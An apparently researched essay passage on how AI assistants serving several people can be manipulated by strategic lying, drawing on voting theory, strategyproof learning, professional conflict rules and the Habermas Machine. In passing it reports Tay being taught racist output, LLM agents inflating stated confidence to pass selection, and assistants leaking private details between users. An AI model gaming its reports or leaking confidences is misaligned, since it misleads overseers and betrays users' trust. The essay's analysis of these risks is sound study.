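Restaurants are harder to handle because people rarely agree on a single scale for arranging them. In the earlier example of four dinners, each of the three main rules lets somebody gain by lying.

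| Rule | Honest winner | The lie | New winner | Liar's true rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | X | Cleo rates Y at 10, not 4 | Y | Rises from 0 to 4 |
| Highest product | Y | Cleo rates Y at 1, not 4 | W | Rises from 4 to 5 |
| Highest minimum | W | Ana rates W at 3, not 5 | Y | Rises from 5 to 9 |

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem extends beyond this example. Their theorem covers any rule that accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and lets at least three different options win. Under any such rule, either one person always gets their favourite of the options that can win, or somebody can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking.

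When there are only two options and the majority wins, nobody has a reason to lie. If the choice is between 19 and 22 degrees, voting for the temperature you like less can only help it win. With more options, asking people how strongly they feel doesn't solve the problem. *Strategyproof Mechanisms*, an introduction to the subject, points out in its discussion of the theorem that richer answers give people more ways to lie. Choosing at random helps only a little. The friends could draw a name and go to that person's favourite restaurant, which gives nobody a reason to lie, but they would then never eat at Y because it is nobody's favourite.

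The theorem shows that there is a lie that would benefit the person telling it, but not that anyone will tell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a would-be liar needs detailed knowledge of other people's preferences and may need to do hard calculations. These obstacles protect well against lying in a large election but poorly in a flat, where Ben has heard Ana complain about the heating for two winters. Some lies are also fairly harmless. When Cleo overrates Y, she replaces a dinner she can't eat with a compromise that many people would consider fairer.

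A facilitator might sometimes make the median usable. The encyclopedia cites evidence from deliberative polls that is consistent with the idea that discussion leads people to see a question along one shared dimension, which makes their preferences closer to single-peaked. If the friends agreed that they were really arguing about price, the assistant could ask each for a budget and take the median.

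### Teaching a robot the wrong lesson

People can manipulate a robot that learns by watching them. In July 2020 Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 30 squares with two people and one robot. Each person showed the robot one route. The robot inferred a single set of goals from both routes, then planned its own route.

The second person did best by taking their own preferred route when the two people wanted similar things, but did better with a misleading route when their goals conflicted. The program that searched for effective misleading routes aimed for twice what the second person wanted minus what the first had shown. With three people, the target becomes three times what the liar wants minus what each of the other two has shown. For the thermostat, this gives 3 × 22 − 18 − 20 = 28, which is what Ben claimed.

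In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (December 2020) proved that a computer can find the best lie of this kind in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. So a designer who uses this common family of learning methods can't count on lies being hard to work out.

### The bandit apprentice

Fickinger and colleagues' July paper also describes a game in which lying has a downside. They call it the *bandit apprentice*, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. The game has a row of arms to pull, each worth a fixed amount to each person. Each person knows only their own amounts, which add up to 1.

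1. In the learning phase, the robot hands control to the people, who each pull an arm *T* times. They receive whatever their chosen arm is worth to them. The robot sees which arm they pulled but not what they got.
2. In the deployment phase, the robot pulls an arm once, trying to get the highest total for the group.

Even if people honestly pull the arms they like best, the robot may not learn which arm is best for them as a group. Suppose three arms are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. Each keeps pulling the arm worth 0.6 to them. The middle arm has the highest total value, 0.8, but nobody pulls it, so the robot has no evidence that it is a good compromise. If the robot served only one person, who always pulled their best arm, it could copy them.

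Lying, though, now means pulling a worse arm and living with it. Let $R^*$ be the value of a person's favourite arm, $\Delta$ the gap between it and their next best, and $\gamma$ any share of honest pulls below 100%. If

$$T>\frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}$$

then anyone who pulls honestly less than a share $\gamma$ of the time would do better by always being honest. Each dishonest pull costs at least $\Delta$, and the most that all the lies together can gain is $R^*$, from the robot's single pull. For Ana, $R^*$ is 0.6 and $\Delta$ is 0.2. With more than 30 pulls, she would lose by being dishonest in more than a tenth of them.

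The result is stronger if the robot treats the arm each person pulled most as that person's vote, and then pulls the arm with the most votes. Ana has to lie in about half of her pulls to change her vote. If every person's favourite arm is worth less than 1 and beats their runner-up by more than 0.1, 21 pulls each are enough to make honesty the best strategy whatever anyone else does. No one is a dictator, and more than two arms can win. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because in their setting casting a false vote doesn't itself reduce a person's reward.

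### Collegial mechanisms

The December paper generalises this idea. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call a game *collegial* if people obtain a large enough fraction of their rewards through their own actions, with the robot adding the rest. Person $i$ chooses what to do so as to maximise

$$\beta\,R_i(\text{own work})+R_i(\text{robot's work})$$

where $\beta$ is how much the person's own work matters to them compared with the robot's. The main result is that honesty is everyone's best strategy if

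$$\beta>\frac{R_{\max}}{g}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward anyone can get, and $g$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. When each person makes one choice and then the robot makes one, the result holds because a person who lies loses at least $\beta g$ and gains at most $R_{\max}$.

The proof holds however the robot combines what it learns, so a designer could use the mean, the highest total or the highest minimum without giving anyone a reason to lie. The weakness is that $\beta$ must be so large that the robot is almost irrelevant. If people rate options in whole numbers from 0 to 10, their own work must matter more than ten times as much as the robot's. If two ratings can differ by as little as 0.1, it must matter more than a hundred times as much.

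Smaller values of $\beta$ still help. Suppose three people vote on three options, with a random draw to settle ties, and the options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ana. A lie can help her only when the other two split their votes between her second and third choices. If she then votes honestly, all three options tie, and the draw is worth a third to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying.

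Now suppose Ana's vote also commits her to using that option once herself, and that this matters as much to her as the group's result ($\beta=1$). Lying gives her 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8, while honesty gives her 0.5 + 0.33, or 0.83. According to the December paper, the share of possible preferences with which a person can gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth. The reduction was only a ninth in the July paper, but the geometry confirms the December figures.

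Fickinger and colleagues also repeated the grid simulation with different values of $\beta$. When $\beta$ was above 100, the second person did best by being honest, and the group's total reward rose significantly. The simulation used a single small grid with one potential liar and one person who was always honest, so the threshold of 100 doesn't carry over to other settings.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. That is plausible for racist jokes, but the same consequences can also discourage honesty. For example, an employee who thinks the boss's launch plan is foolish has good reason not to say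 so from a work account.

### Finding the compromise

Even honest people reveal only their favourites, so both papers propose a form of *shared control* to learn more. In each round, every person picks an option, and the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't picked it before. Since the process may stop after any round, people have a reason to pick their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An option earns 1 point for a first pick, ½ for a second and ⅓ for a third. If the process reaches the end, the robot chooses an option at random, with probability proportional to its points.

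Even in the worst case, the best possible total reward is provably at most on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times what this method gets, where $M$ is the number of options. The bound doesn't depend on the number of people, but it is loose. With the four dinners, the method would end early half the time and choose a restaurant completely at random. Overall, X would have about a 31% chance of being chosen, Z 25%, Y 23% and W 22%. Z would be more likely than Y even though Z has the lowest total of the four. The friends would also have had to eat a great many dinners first.

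### When a lie costs only a few words

Current assistants are a poor fit for collegial mechanisms because people mostly tell them what they want in words. Ben can type "I'm freezing" while he is warm under a blanket, so $\beta$ is close to zero.

An assistant could look at behaviour instead, such as how warm Ben keeps his own bedroom. To fake a taste for 28 degrees, he would have to sleep in that heat. But if one uncomfortable night persuaded the assistant to keep the living room at 22 for the next ninety evenings, Ben might think it worthwhile. The longer an assistant acts on what it has learned, the less the initial discomfort of lying matters, so it would have to keep checking. Ben might also reasonably object to the assistant studying his bedroom.

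Yang and colleagues' formal model has no mechanism to make people report their utilities truthfully, but their precedence rule partly does this by accident. If Ana always outranks Ben, she can simply say what she wants, and Ben can't overrule her by exaggerating. This is a reason, independent of ownership, to give administrators and account holders precedence, although it makes the highest-ranked person a dictator in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's sense. The rule stops encouraging truthful reports when two people have the same rank or when Ben can lie about his.

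Most recent research concerns the people who rate answers to train a model, who can also mislead it easily. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, treats these raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their ratings. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also proved that, in the worst case, no fully strategyproof method can achieve more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare with $k$ raters.

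The proposed remedy is a version of the median. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature separately, and plans cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of examples each person rates, so quadrupling the examples roughly halves it. The method assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which may be roughly true of an answer's length and warmth but not of a restaurant's price and quality. The guarantee on welfare also improves with the number of raters, so it offers little assurance to a household of three.

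*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another approach, which uses payments. In the standard design, each person pays for the loss their report causes others. Suppose 22 degrees instead of 19 is worth $3 a night to Ben, and 19 instead of 22 is worth $2 to Ana. The assistant picks 22 and charges Ben $2. He gains nothing by exaggerating, since the charge depends only on Ana's report. If Ana claimed $4, she would get 19 degrees but pay $3 for something worth $2 to her. As with the gas bill, though, payments favour whoever can afford to pay more.

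Honest reports don't guarantee equal influence. *The Alignment Game* (2025) studies two parties whose preferences repeatedly shape a model's output, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting its preferences. Their influence comes instead from how the process develops over time.

People's own agents may soon do the exaggerating for them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents reported how confident they were in their answers. When the system selected agents by their stated confidence, the agents raised it by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their answers and evidence stayed the same. Of the agents that could pass the selection cutoff by raising their stated confidence, 95.8% did. Adding a score that penalised misplaced confidence cut the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still passed the cutoff.

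These were models reporting confidence, not residents reporting how cold they felt. But if Ana and Ben each send an agent to negotiate the heating, the agents may well exaggerate without being told to. Penalising them for it would also be harder, because an assistant can check a confident answer against the facts, but only Ben knows how warm he likes the room.

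## Lawyers, brokers and mediators who serve more than one side

Lawyers, real-estate brokers and mediators often work for people who would gain by misleading them or each other. These professions rely on rules about who counts as a client, what the professional must keep secret and when the professional must stop working for them, rather than on a voting rule that makes lying unprofitable. The rules below are American and vary by state.

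### One lawyer for several clients

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are opening a bakery and want one lawyer to write their partnership agreement. They agree about the bakery, but every share of the profits that goes to Ana comes from Ben or Cleo. Under Rule 1.7 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which the states adopt in their own versions, a lawyer has a conflict when one client's interests directly oppose another's, or when duties to one client could seriously limit the work for another. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest Current Clients* (2023) still lets the lawyer take all three clients on four conditions:

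1. The lawyer reasonably believes that each client will get competent and diligent representation.
2. No law forbids the arrangement.
3. No client is making a claim against another in the same lawsuit or similar proceeding.
4. Each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

FindLaw's *Dealing With Conflicts In Joint Representation Of Defendants In Mass Tort Litigation* defines informed consent as agreement given after the lawyer has explained the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. When the lawyer has several clients, the explanation must include the effects on loyalty, confidentiality and attorney-client privilege, according to the International Franchise Association's *Confidentiality Loyalty and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). The bakery's lawyer, for instance, would have to tell the partners that nobody will push for a larger share for Ana at Ben's expense, and that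 if they later sue each other, none of them can use privilege to keep their joint discussions out of the case.

Some conflicts remain even if everyone consents. In 2023, Georgia prosecutors tried to disqualify a lawyer who represented several of the state's Republican "alternate electors" from the 2020 election, because some of those clients had allegedly accused another of a crime. The law firm HWG, in *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (2023), found it hard to see how anyone could diligently represent both the accuser and the accused. This is why the first condition is partly objective and isn't met if no reasonable lawyer would expect to represent all the clients well.

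Co-clients usually can't keep secrets from each other. The official comments on Rule 1.7 advise the lawyer to tell clients at the start that anything relevant will be shared with all of them, and that the lawyer will have to withdraw if one of them wants to hide something material from the rest. The clients can agree to exceptions, such as a trade secret that isn't needed for the joint work.

Lawyers who leave it vague whether they will share one client's secrets with the other can get into serious trouble. In *A. v. B.* (1999), a New Jersey firm was planning a married couple's estates when it learned that the husband had fathered a child with another woman. The state's supreme court allowed the firm to tell the wife that the child existed. Two years earlier, the Florida Bar had considered a situation in which a husband told the couple's lawyer about a secret bequest to a woman he'd had an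 affair with. It concluded that the lawyer could not tell the wife and had to stop representing both of them.

When joint work breaks down, the lawyer ordinarily has to withdraw from representing everyone. Under a separate rule on former clients, the lawyer can't then represent Ana against Ben in the same matter unless Ben gives informed consent. This protects what Ben told the lawyer during the joint work, but it makes failure expensive. Suppose a joint lawyer costs the bakers $3,000 and three separate lawyers would cost $7,500. If they pay for the joint work and it fails, the total is $10,500. Sharing a lawyer has the lower expected cost if the chance of failure is below 60%, but it is a much worse choice for anyone with something to hide from the others.

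### The intermediary rule

From 1983, the Model Rules also contained Rule 2.2, which covered lawyers who acted as an "intermediary" between clients. The lawyer had to expect a result that suited all the clients, believe that each could make informed decisions, and see little risk of harm to anyone if the attempt failed. Any client could end the arrangement by asking the lawyer to withdraw, and the lawyer then couldn't represent any of them in that matter.

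The ABA deleted Rule 2.2, which covered intermediation, in 2002. The commission that recommended this thought lawyers had never properly understood how intermediation differed from ordinary representation or from mediation. Rule 2.2 was also stricter than Rule 1.7, and nothing clearly stopped a lawyer who disliked its limits from treating the same work as ordinary joint representation. The notes to *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 2.2* (2009) cite the confusion with mediation as a reason for Vermont's deletion of the rule. The ABA addressed joint representation in the comments on Rule 1.7 and mediation in a new Rule 2.4. A few states kept something like the old rule, and the comments in Tennessee's *Tenn. R. Sup. Ct. 1.7* still refer lawyers to a Rule 2.2 for cooperative joint work.

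Lawyers with years of training couldn't distinguish "intermediary" from similar roles, so an ordinary user is unlikely to guess which role a shared assistant is playing. OpenAI suggested ChatGPT as a referee for group chats, but a referee, a joint adviser and a mediator would each treat a private confession differently.

### One broker for buyer and seller

A broker who represents both the buyer and the seller of a house is a *dual agent*. Both clients want the sale to happen, but they disagree about the price, which is most of what they are negotiating.

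Suppose Ben is asking $500,000 for a house but would accept $470,000, and Cleo would pay up to $510,000. A broker working only for Cleo could try to find out how keen Ben is to sell and advise her to start low. A dual agent, who represents both of them, may know both limits but generally can't reveal either without permission, and can't coach one client against the other. Both clients still get honest dealing, reasonable care and information about the condition of the house, but they lose the broker's advice on price.

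Dual agency also limits a broker's ordinary duty to obey a client. Oregon Realtors warns that obedience can cause problems when an agent represents both sides, which is why statutes on dual agency forbid actions that harm either party. If Cleo told a dual agent to exploit Ben's mortgage deadline, the agent would have to refuse.

States that allow dual agency generally require disclosure and consent. Colorado, Florida and Kansas are among the states that forbid it. A Florida broker can instead act as a "transaction broker", who helps both sides complete the sale without giving either undivided loyalty. In practice this can look very much like dual agency, but a transaction broker does not promise either side full advocacy and then limit it in a disclosure form.

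*Horiike v. Coldwell Banker*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 2016, shows how easily two apparently separate agents can become one dual agent. Hiroshi Horiike had bought a Malibu mansion that the seller's agent advertised as having about 15,000 square feet of living space, although public records suggested a smaller figure. Horiike had his own agent, from a different office, but both agents worked for Coldwell Banker. The court held that the seller's agent, like the brokerage, owed Horiike a duty to find out and disclose facts that affected the property's value. It did not require the agent to reveal the seller's bargaining position. The California Association of Realtors had supported the brokerage in its *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Defendants* (2016).

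The ruling rests on a California statute about real estate, so it doesn't extend to chatbots. But it raises an awkward question about Ana and Ben, who are editing a shared page with separate ChatGPT sessions, because the sessions resemble two salespeople from one brokerage. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises a similar case in which one customer's AI agent haggles with another's and the same company runs both.

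### Does dual agency change the price?

Commissions give some reason to worry about a broker who represents both sides. Suppose each side's broker gets 3% of the sale price. If Ben takes an outside buyer's offer of $500,000, his broker earns $15,000. If he takes $480,000 from a buyer his broker also represents, the broker collects both commissions, or $28,800. The second sale brings Ben $20,000 less before commissions and earns his broker $13,800 more.

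The evidence on whether dual agency lowers sale prices is mixed. J'Noel Gardiner, Jeffrey Heisler and colleagues (2007) studied house sales in Hawaii, which began to require full disclosure of dual agency in 1984. They estimated that dual agency lowered sale prices by 8.0% before the law and 1.4% after it. Disclosure may have reduced the effect, but other changes in the market could also explain the difference. Vrinda Kadiyali, Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon (2014) studied sales on Long Island and found little effect on prices overall.

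A broker who represents only one side can also have interests that conflict with the client's. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008) found that agents near Chicago sold their own homes for about 3.7% more than comparable homes belonging to clients, and left them on the market about nine and a half days longer. An agent who waits for a better offer on a client's house does extra work but receives only a small share of the increase in price. Price studies therefore compare dual agents with ordinary agents who have conflicts of their own.

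### A mediator represents nobody

A mediator helps people negotiate but has no client among them. *ABA Adopts Three New Rules* (Simon, 2002) describes Rule 2.4, on lawyers who serve as neutrals, which the ABA adopted in February 2002. Under the rule, a lawyer acting as a neutral must tell people who have no lawyer that the neutral isn't representing them. If someone still seems confused, the lawyer must explain how a neutral differs from a lawyer who represents a client.

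Three American professional bodies, including the ABA, adopted the current *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* in 2005. Under the first standard, self-determination, the parties make their own free and informed choices about the process and the result. Mediators can't guarantee that every choice is informed, but where appropriate they should point out the value of consulting other professionals. Mediators must also be impartial, meaning free from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and must withdraw if they can't remain so.

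Mediators often meet each party alone. Unless Ben agrees, the mediator may not pass on what he says in a private session, even indirectly. This is the reverse of the usual rule for co-clients, and the confidentiality helps a mediator discover deals that the parties would miss. If Ben and Cleo each told the mediator their limit for the house, the mediator would know that they could agree on any price between $470,000 and $510,000, and could encourage them to keep talking without revealing either number.

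In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had an AI hold the private sessions, but only after the parties had struck a deal. They reasoned that a buyer in a hurry hides the deadline while the price is open because the seller could exploit it, but can safely mention it afterwards. Pairs of online participants negotiated the sale of a fictional web domain. In one group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted.

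Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The AI left the price alone in 73 of the 75 and mostly added terms that people had forgotten, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. These participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among pairs who got no such help. The comparison group wasn't interviewed, so some of that gap may come from the pleasant experience of being interviewed and offered a "win-win" deal. Accepting a proposal also doesn't prove that it is better. The stakes were a bonus of up to $3, and Yang and Nyarko didn't test whether anyone would value the new terms later.

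### Can a mediator be neutral between unequals?

Suppose Ana and Ben are a couple, and Ana has run their finances for ten years while Ben has never opened a bank statement. If a mediator gives each of them twenty minutes to speak, Ana will probably do better, even though the mediator has treated them identically.

Mediators have argued for decades about how neutral they should be. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind contended that mediators in environmental disputes should take some responsibility for the fairness of the result, including for people who weren't part of the negotiations. Joseph Stulberg replied that this would destroy the neutrality that makes the parties trust a mediator. In 1991 Trina Grillo argued that compulsory mediation of custody disputes could harm women, partly because mediators discouraged the expression of anger. Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin, who studied recorded sessions,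 added that the party who speaks first can set the story that the other has to respond to.

Part of this dispute disappears if a mediator can stay neutral about the outcome while helping one side more with the process. They could spend an hour making sure Ben understands the accounts and still have no opinion on how much he should get. The harder problem is that even an informed Ben may accept a bad deal because he can't hold out for a better one or is afraid of Ana, and explaining the accounts won't change either.

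Intervening may be particularly hard for an AI mediator. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), participants helped design an AI that could translate between disciplines, give advice or challenge a team's assumptions. They saw its neutrality as less secure when it advised or challenged than when it translated. Its detachment made it seem fair, but during a deadlock they could also dismiss its challenges because it wouldn't share responsibility for the consequences.

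### Instructions from two principals

Agency law applies more generally to people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, allows two or more *co-principals* to appoint one agent for the same matter. It also requires an agent to follow all of a principal's lawful instructions. If Ana and Ben ask an agent to sell their car, and Ana then tells the agent to accept $9,000 while Ben insists on $11,000, the agent can't follow both instructions.

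The Restatement's main rules don't rank one co-principal above another or give priority to the latest instruction. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who observes that agency law focuses more on an agent's duty to one principal than on conflicts among several. Kolt also cites a comment in the Restatement for one solution, getting the consent of all the principals. Kolt considers this impractical for an AI system with millions of users, but the car has only two owners to ask.

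Unless the owners have agreed otherwise, it is safest for the agent to hold off selling the car and consult them. Claude reportedly handles an open disagreement in Slack in a similar way, which also favours whoever wants to wait. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, however, the later instruction would take precedence. Ana and Ben could avoid the standstill by agreeing beforehand that either may accept any offer above $10,000.

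A different rule applies when the co-principals are dealing with each other, as when Ana sells Ben her half of the car. The agent must tell each of them that it is serving both, deal fairly with both, and disclose any facts that would reasonably affect their decisions. The most Ben would pay is such a fact for Ana, but an agent normally may not use or share a principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. Under the Restatement, the agent needn't disclose what a principal has chosen not to know, so Ana and Ben can agree in advance not to hear each other's limits, much as a dual agent's clients do.

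A trustee's duty is a closer match when a decision can't wait. Kolt notes that the law can require a trustee to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. That gives the trustee authority to decide, which Ana and Ben never gave the agent selling their car.

### A couple asks for a separation agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben, a married couple with a daughter, Mia, ask the assistant they share to draft a separation agreement. They have $60,000 in joint savings. Ana privately tells the assistant that she would settle for $25,000 to get this over with. Ben privately mentions another $20,000, saved during the marriage, in an account Ana doesn't know about.

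| | Joint lawyer | Dual agent | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana would take $25,000 | Shares it, or withdraws if she objects | Keeps it secret | Keeps it secret unless she agrees |
| Ben's hidden account | Shares it, or withdraws if he objects | Discloses it as part of the property | Keeps it secret, urges Ben to disclose it, and stops if he won't |
| "Should I accept this?" | Advises both, but not one against the other | Doesn't advise on the amount | Suggests independent advice |
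| A bitter fight over Mia | Withdraws from representing both | Has no clear duty to stop | Continues if both can still negotiate freely |

The broker's column fits this case least well, because nobody is buying a house, but its treatment of the two secrets is still useful. Ana's willingness to settle is a bargaining position, and she should be able to keep it to herself. Ben's account is part of what they are dividing. If it is left out, an "equal" split gives Ana $30,000 of the $80,000 total, or 37.5%.

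Many lawyers wouldn't represent this couple jointly, because a divorce is a court case with a spouse on each side and the dispute could turn hostile at any point. But in *Klemm v. Superior Court* (1977), a California appeals court accepted that one lawyer could represent both spouses at an uncontested hearing if they gave informed written consent. The wife had agreed to go without child support while she was receiving public assistance, and the county objected. Two spouses can agree on terms that affect people outside the conversation, including Mia.

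Mediation is the best starting point for the assistant, but Ana and Ben should discuss money only in a thread that both can read, as they would in joint representation. A human mediator can usually be trusted to remember what came from which private session, but models in tests of shared assistants have often passed on details that they should have withheld. With a shared thread, the assistant would have no private financial details to leak. Ana would have to keep her $25,000 limit to herself, but that is a small loss compared with having it appear in the next draft.

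Yang and Nyarko's timing could allow private sessions again for smaller matters. Once Ana and Ben have settled the money, each could privately tell the assistant about preferences such as a moving date. Ben's account still wouldn't be safe to confide, because it changes what a fair settlement would have been. According to Divorce.law, a legal marketing site, California requires spouses to exchange financial disclosures and lets courts set aside judgments obtained through fraud, duress or mistake.

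The assistant can explain in the shared thread how courts usually treat savings from a marriage, so that both spouses read the same answer. It shouldn't tell Ana in a private chat to hold out for $35,000 while it is still drafting for both. It also shouldn't accept one spouse's summary of what "we" have agreed. *Why AI cannot replace a family lawyer*, from the British law firm Ellis Jones, warns that AI-drafted terms may favour whoever wrote the prompt. The firm has an interest in selling its own services, but the warning is sensible. Willison (2025) quotes a *Futurism* report of a woman who fed ChatGPT leading questions in the car until it berated her wife in front of their children. Each spouse should confirm the facts and the terms separately before the assistant drafts anything.

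The no-secrets rule can be dangerous if Ben is afraid of Ana, because he can't say so in a thread she reads. Under the Model Standards, a mediator who learns of domestic abuse must take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation. The assistant therefore needs a private way to receive a warning about safety, even if it refuses private messages about money. It should then stop drafting and direct Ben to help without telling Ana what he said. Ana will still learn something from an unexplained stop, as the wife would have from the Florida lawyer's withdrawal. If the assistant also stops for ordinary reasons, such as an unresolved dispute over Mia, it will be harder for Ana to tell why it stopped.

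### Where the professional analogy fails

A lawyer who betrays a co-client can lose their licence and have to pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, points out that an AI system can't bear liability, and argues that only the company providing it could be the legal agent. The company's terms of service may then limit what Ana or Ben can recover. Professional rules rely on someone facing a penalty for breaking them, and copying the rules into a prompt doesn't create that penalty.

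The company that provides the assistant may also be serving its own interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that secret instructions from a provider could make an agent disloyal to its user. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, finds existing agency law inadequate for such hidden influences but would adapt it rather than abandon it. If the assistant recommended a paid divorce service that gave the company a commission, it could be disloyal to both Ana and Ben even while being impartial between them.

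*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that the law should treat companies that develop or deploy agents as *fiduciaries*, meaning that they would have a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. It argues that disclosure isn't enough, because users can't see the options an agent passed over. The mixed evidence on house prices doesn't settle whether this is right, though a home seller can at least get a second valuation. The paper also discusses a draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, which would bar agents from benefiting their providers "to the detriment of the user". That wording would cover the commission, but it doesn't help when one user's gain is the other's loss.

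*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) likewise bases duties on the relationship between a developer and an individual user, and leaves conflicts between users to later work. It does take a useful sequence from fiduciary law for a developer's own conflicts of interest. The developer should eliminate the conflict if possible, otherwise neutralise it, and stop if neither works. The same sequence would suit Ana and Ben. Separate advisers would eliminate the assistant's conflict, and a shared thread with no private bargaining would partly neutralise it. If Ben insisted on hiding the account, the assistant would have to stop.

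An assistant can stop easily, though, and stopping may achieve very little. When a joint lawyer withdraws, the rule on former clients keeps that lawyer from helping Ana against Ben, but when the assistant stops, Ana can open a private chat with the same model a minute later. Banning her from every copy of the model would be absurd, since Ben can use one too. Instead, the company should keep anything Ben said privately out of Ana's new chat, and anything Ana said privately out of Ben's, while letting both keep the shared thread.

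Neither should assume that a court will protect those records. In *Heppner*, a federal judge denied privilege to a defendant's exchanges with an AI tool. Divorce.law warns that after this ruling, a spouse's lawyer could ask about AI use and seek the full chat history. The warning matters more as people use chatbots during their separations. Washingtonian's *More Couples Are Using AI to Handle Their Divorce* (2025) quotes a lawyer who sees many people run messages through ChatGPT before sending them to an ex. Before Ana or Ben types anything private, the assistant should tell them that it isn't their lawyer and that the other side may later read the conversation.

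## One message for the group or a separate message for each member

An assistant that mediates between Ana and Ben has to decide what to write in their shared thread and what, if anything, to tell each of them privately. Some researchers have trained models to write one statement that a group can accept. Others have put AI facilitators into live discussions, and one recent experiment compared messages to the whole group with private messages to each member.

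### A statement chosen by simulated election

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to write statements for groups of four or five people in the UK. Each participant first wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The system then worked in three steps:

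1. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A second model, the reward model, read one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how strongly that person would agree with it. It repeated this for every person and every candidate.
3. The system combined the predictions into a group score, using the same family of formulas as in the example of the four dinners, and showed the group the candidate with the highest score.

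On questions that divided a group, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's agreement in 40.8% of rounds. Participants preferred their favourite AI statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time, though members had not written their opinions to win agreement.

Bakker and colleagues left some members' opinions out of some statements without telling them. Those members agreed with the result less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about as highly as the others did. The model was therefore using the particular opinions it was given, not just writing well. So a member who says nothing, as Cleo did in the group chat, can expect a well-written statement that suits her less.

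Switching between the highest average, the highest product and the highest minimum made no reliable difference to how much people agreed, although these rules pick three different restaurants for Ana, Ben and Cleo. One likely reason is that a text can accommodate several positions, so one statement can do well under all three rules.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the system into the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. The new system ranks the candidates by each person's predicted approval, then uses the rankings to hold a simulated election. Using rankings avoids comparing the strength of one person's feelings with another's and gives people less to gain by exaggerating.

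The voting rule compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If the results form a cycle, a procedure such as the Schulze method breaks it by comparing the margins of victory. The rule also has to handle near-copies, since a language model can easily write the same compromise three times. Suppose three of five members want a compromise and two want a firm statement. If each member had one vote and the three split theirs among three versions of the compromise, the firm statement would win by two votes to one. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that prevents this kind of vote splitting.

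A ranking also doesn't show how much somebody dislikes an option. In the dinner example, this rule, like a simple majority vote, would choose X, which Cleo rated 0. The Habermas Machine partly makes up for this by having each member privately write a critique of the winner after they vote on a first set of statements. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the members vote again.

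### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators weren't professionals, and the machine used Chinchilla, a model that is now several generations old.

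The critiques helped. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one, and in a separate test people ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given the critiques than when it hadn't. An analysis of the texts suggested that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in first statements, matching the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in revised ones.

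People's own positions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a proposal and the share that disagreed, which is 100 points for a unanimous group and 0 for an even split. The gap grew by about eight points after the AI-mediated rounds. It didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation rather than from the AI itself.

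The same team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who deliberated for an hour a week over three weeks. The main results held up, which makes it less likely that the first results depended on who signs up for online studies. The assembly is weaker evidence than a replication by another team, because the system, procedure and researchers were the same.

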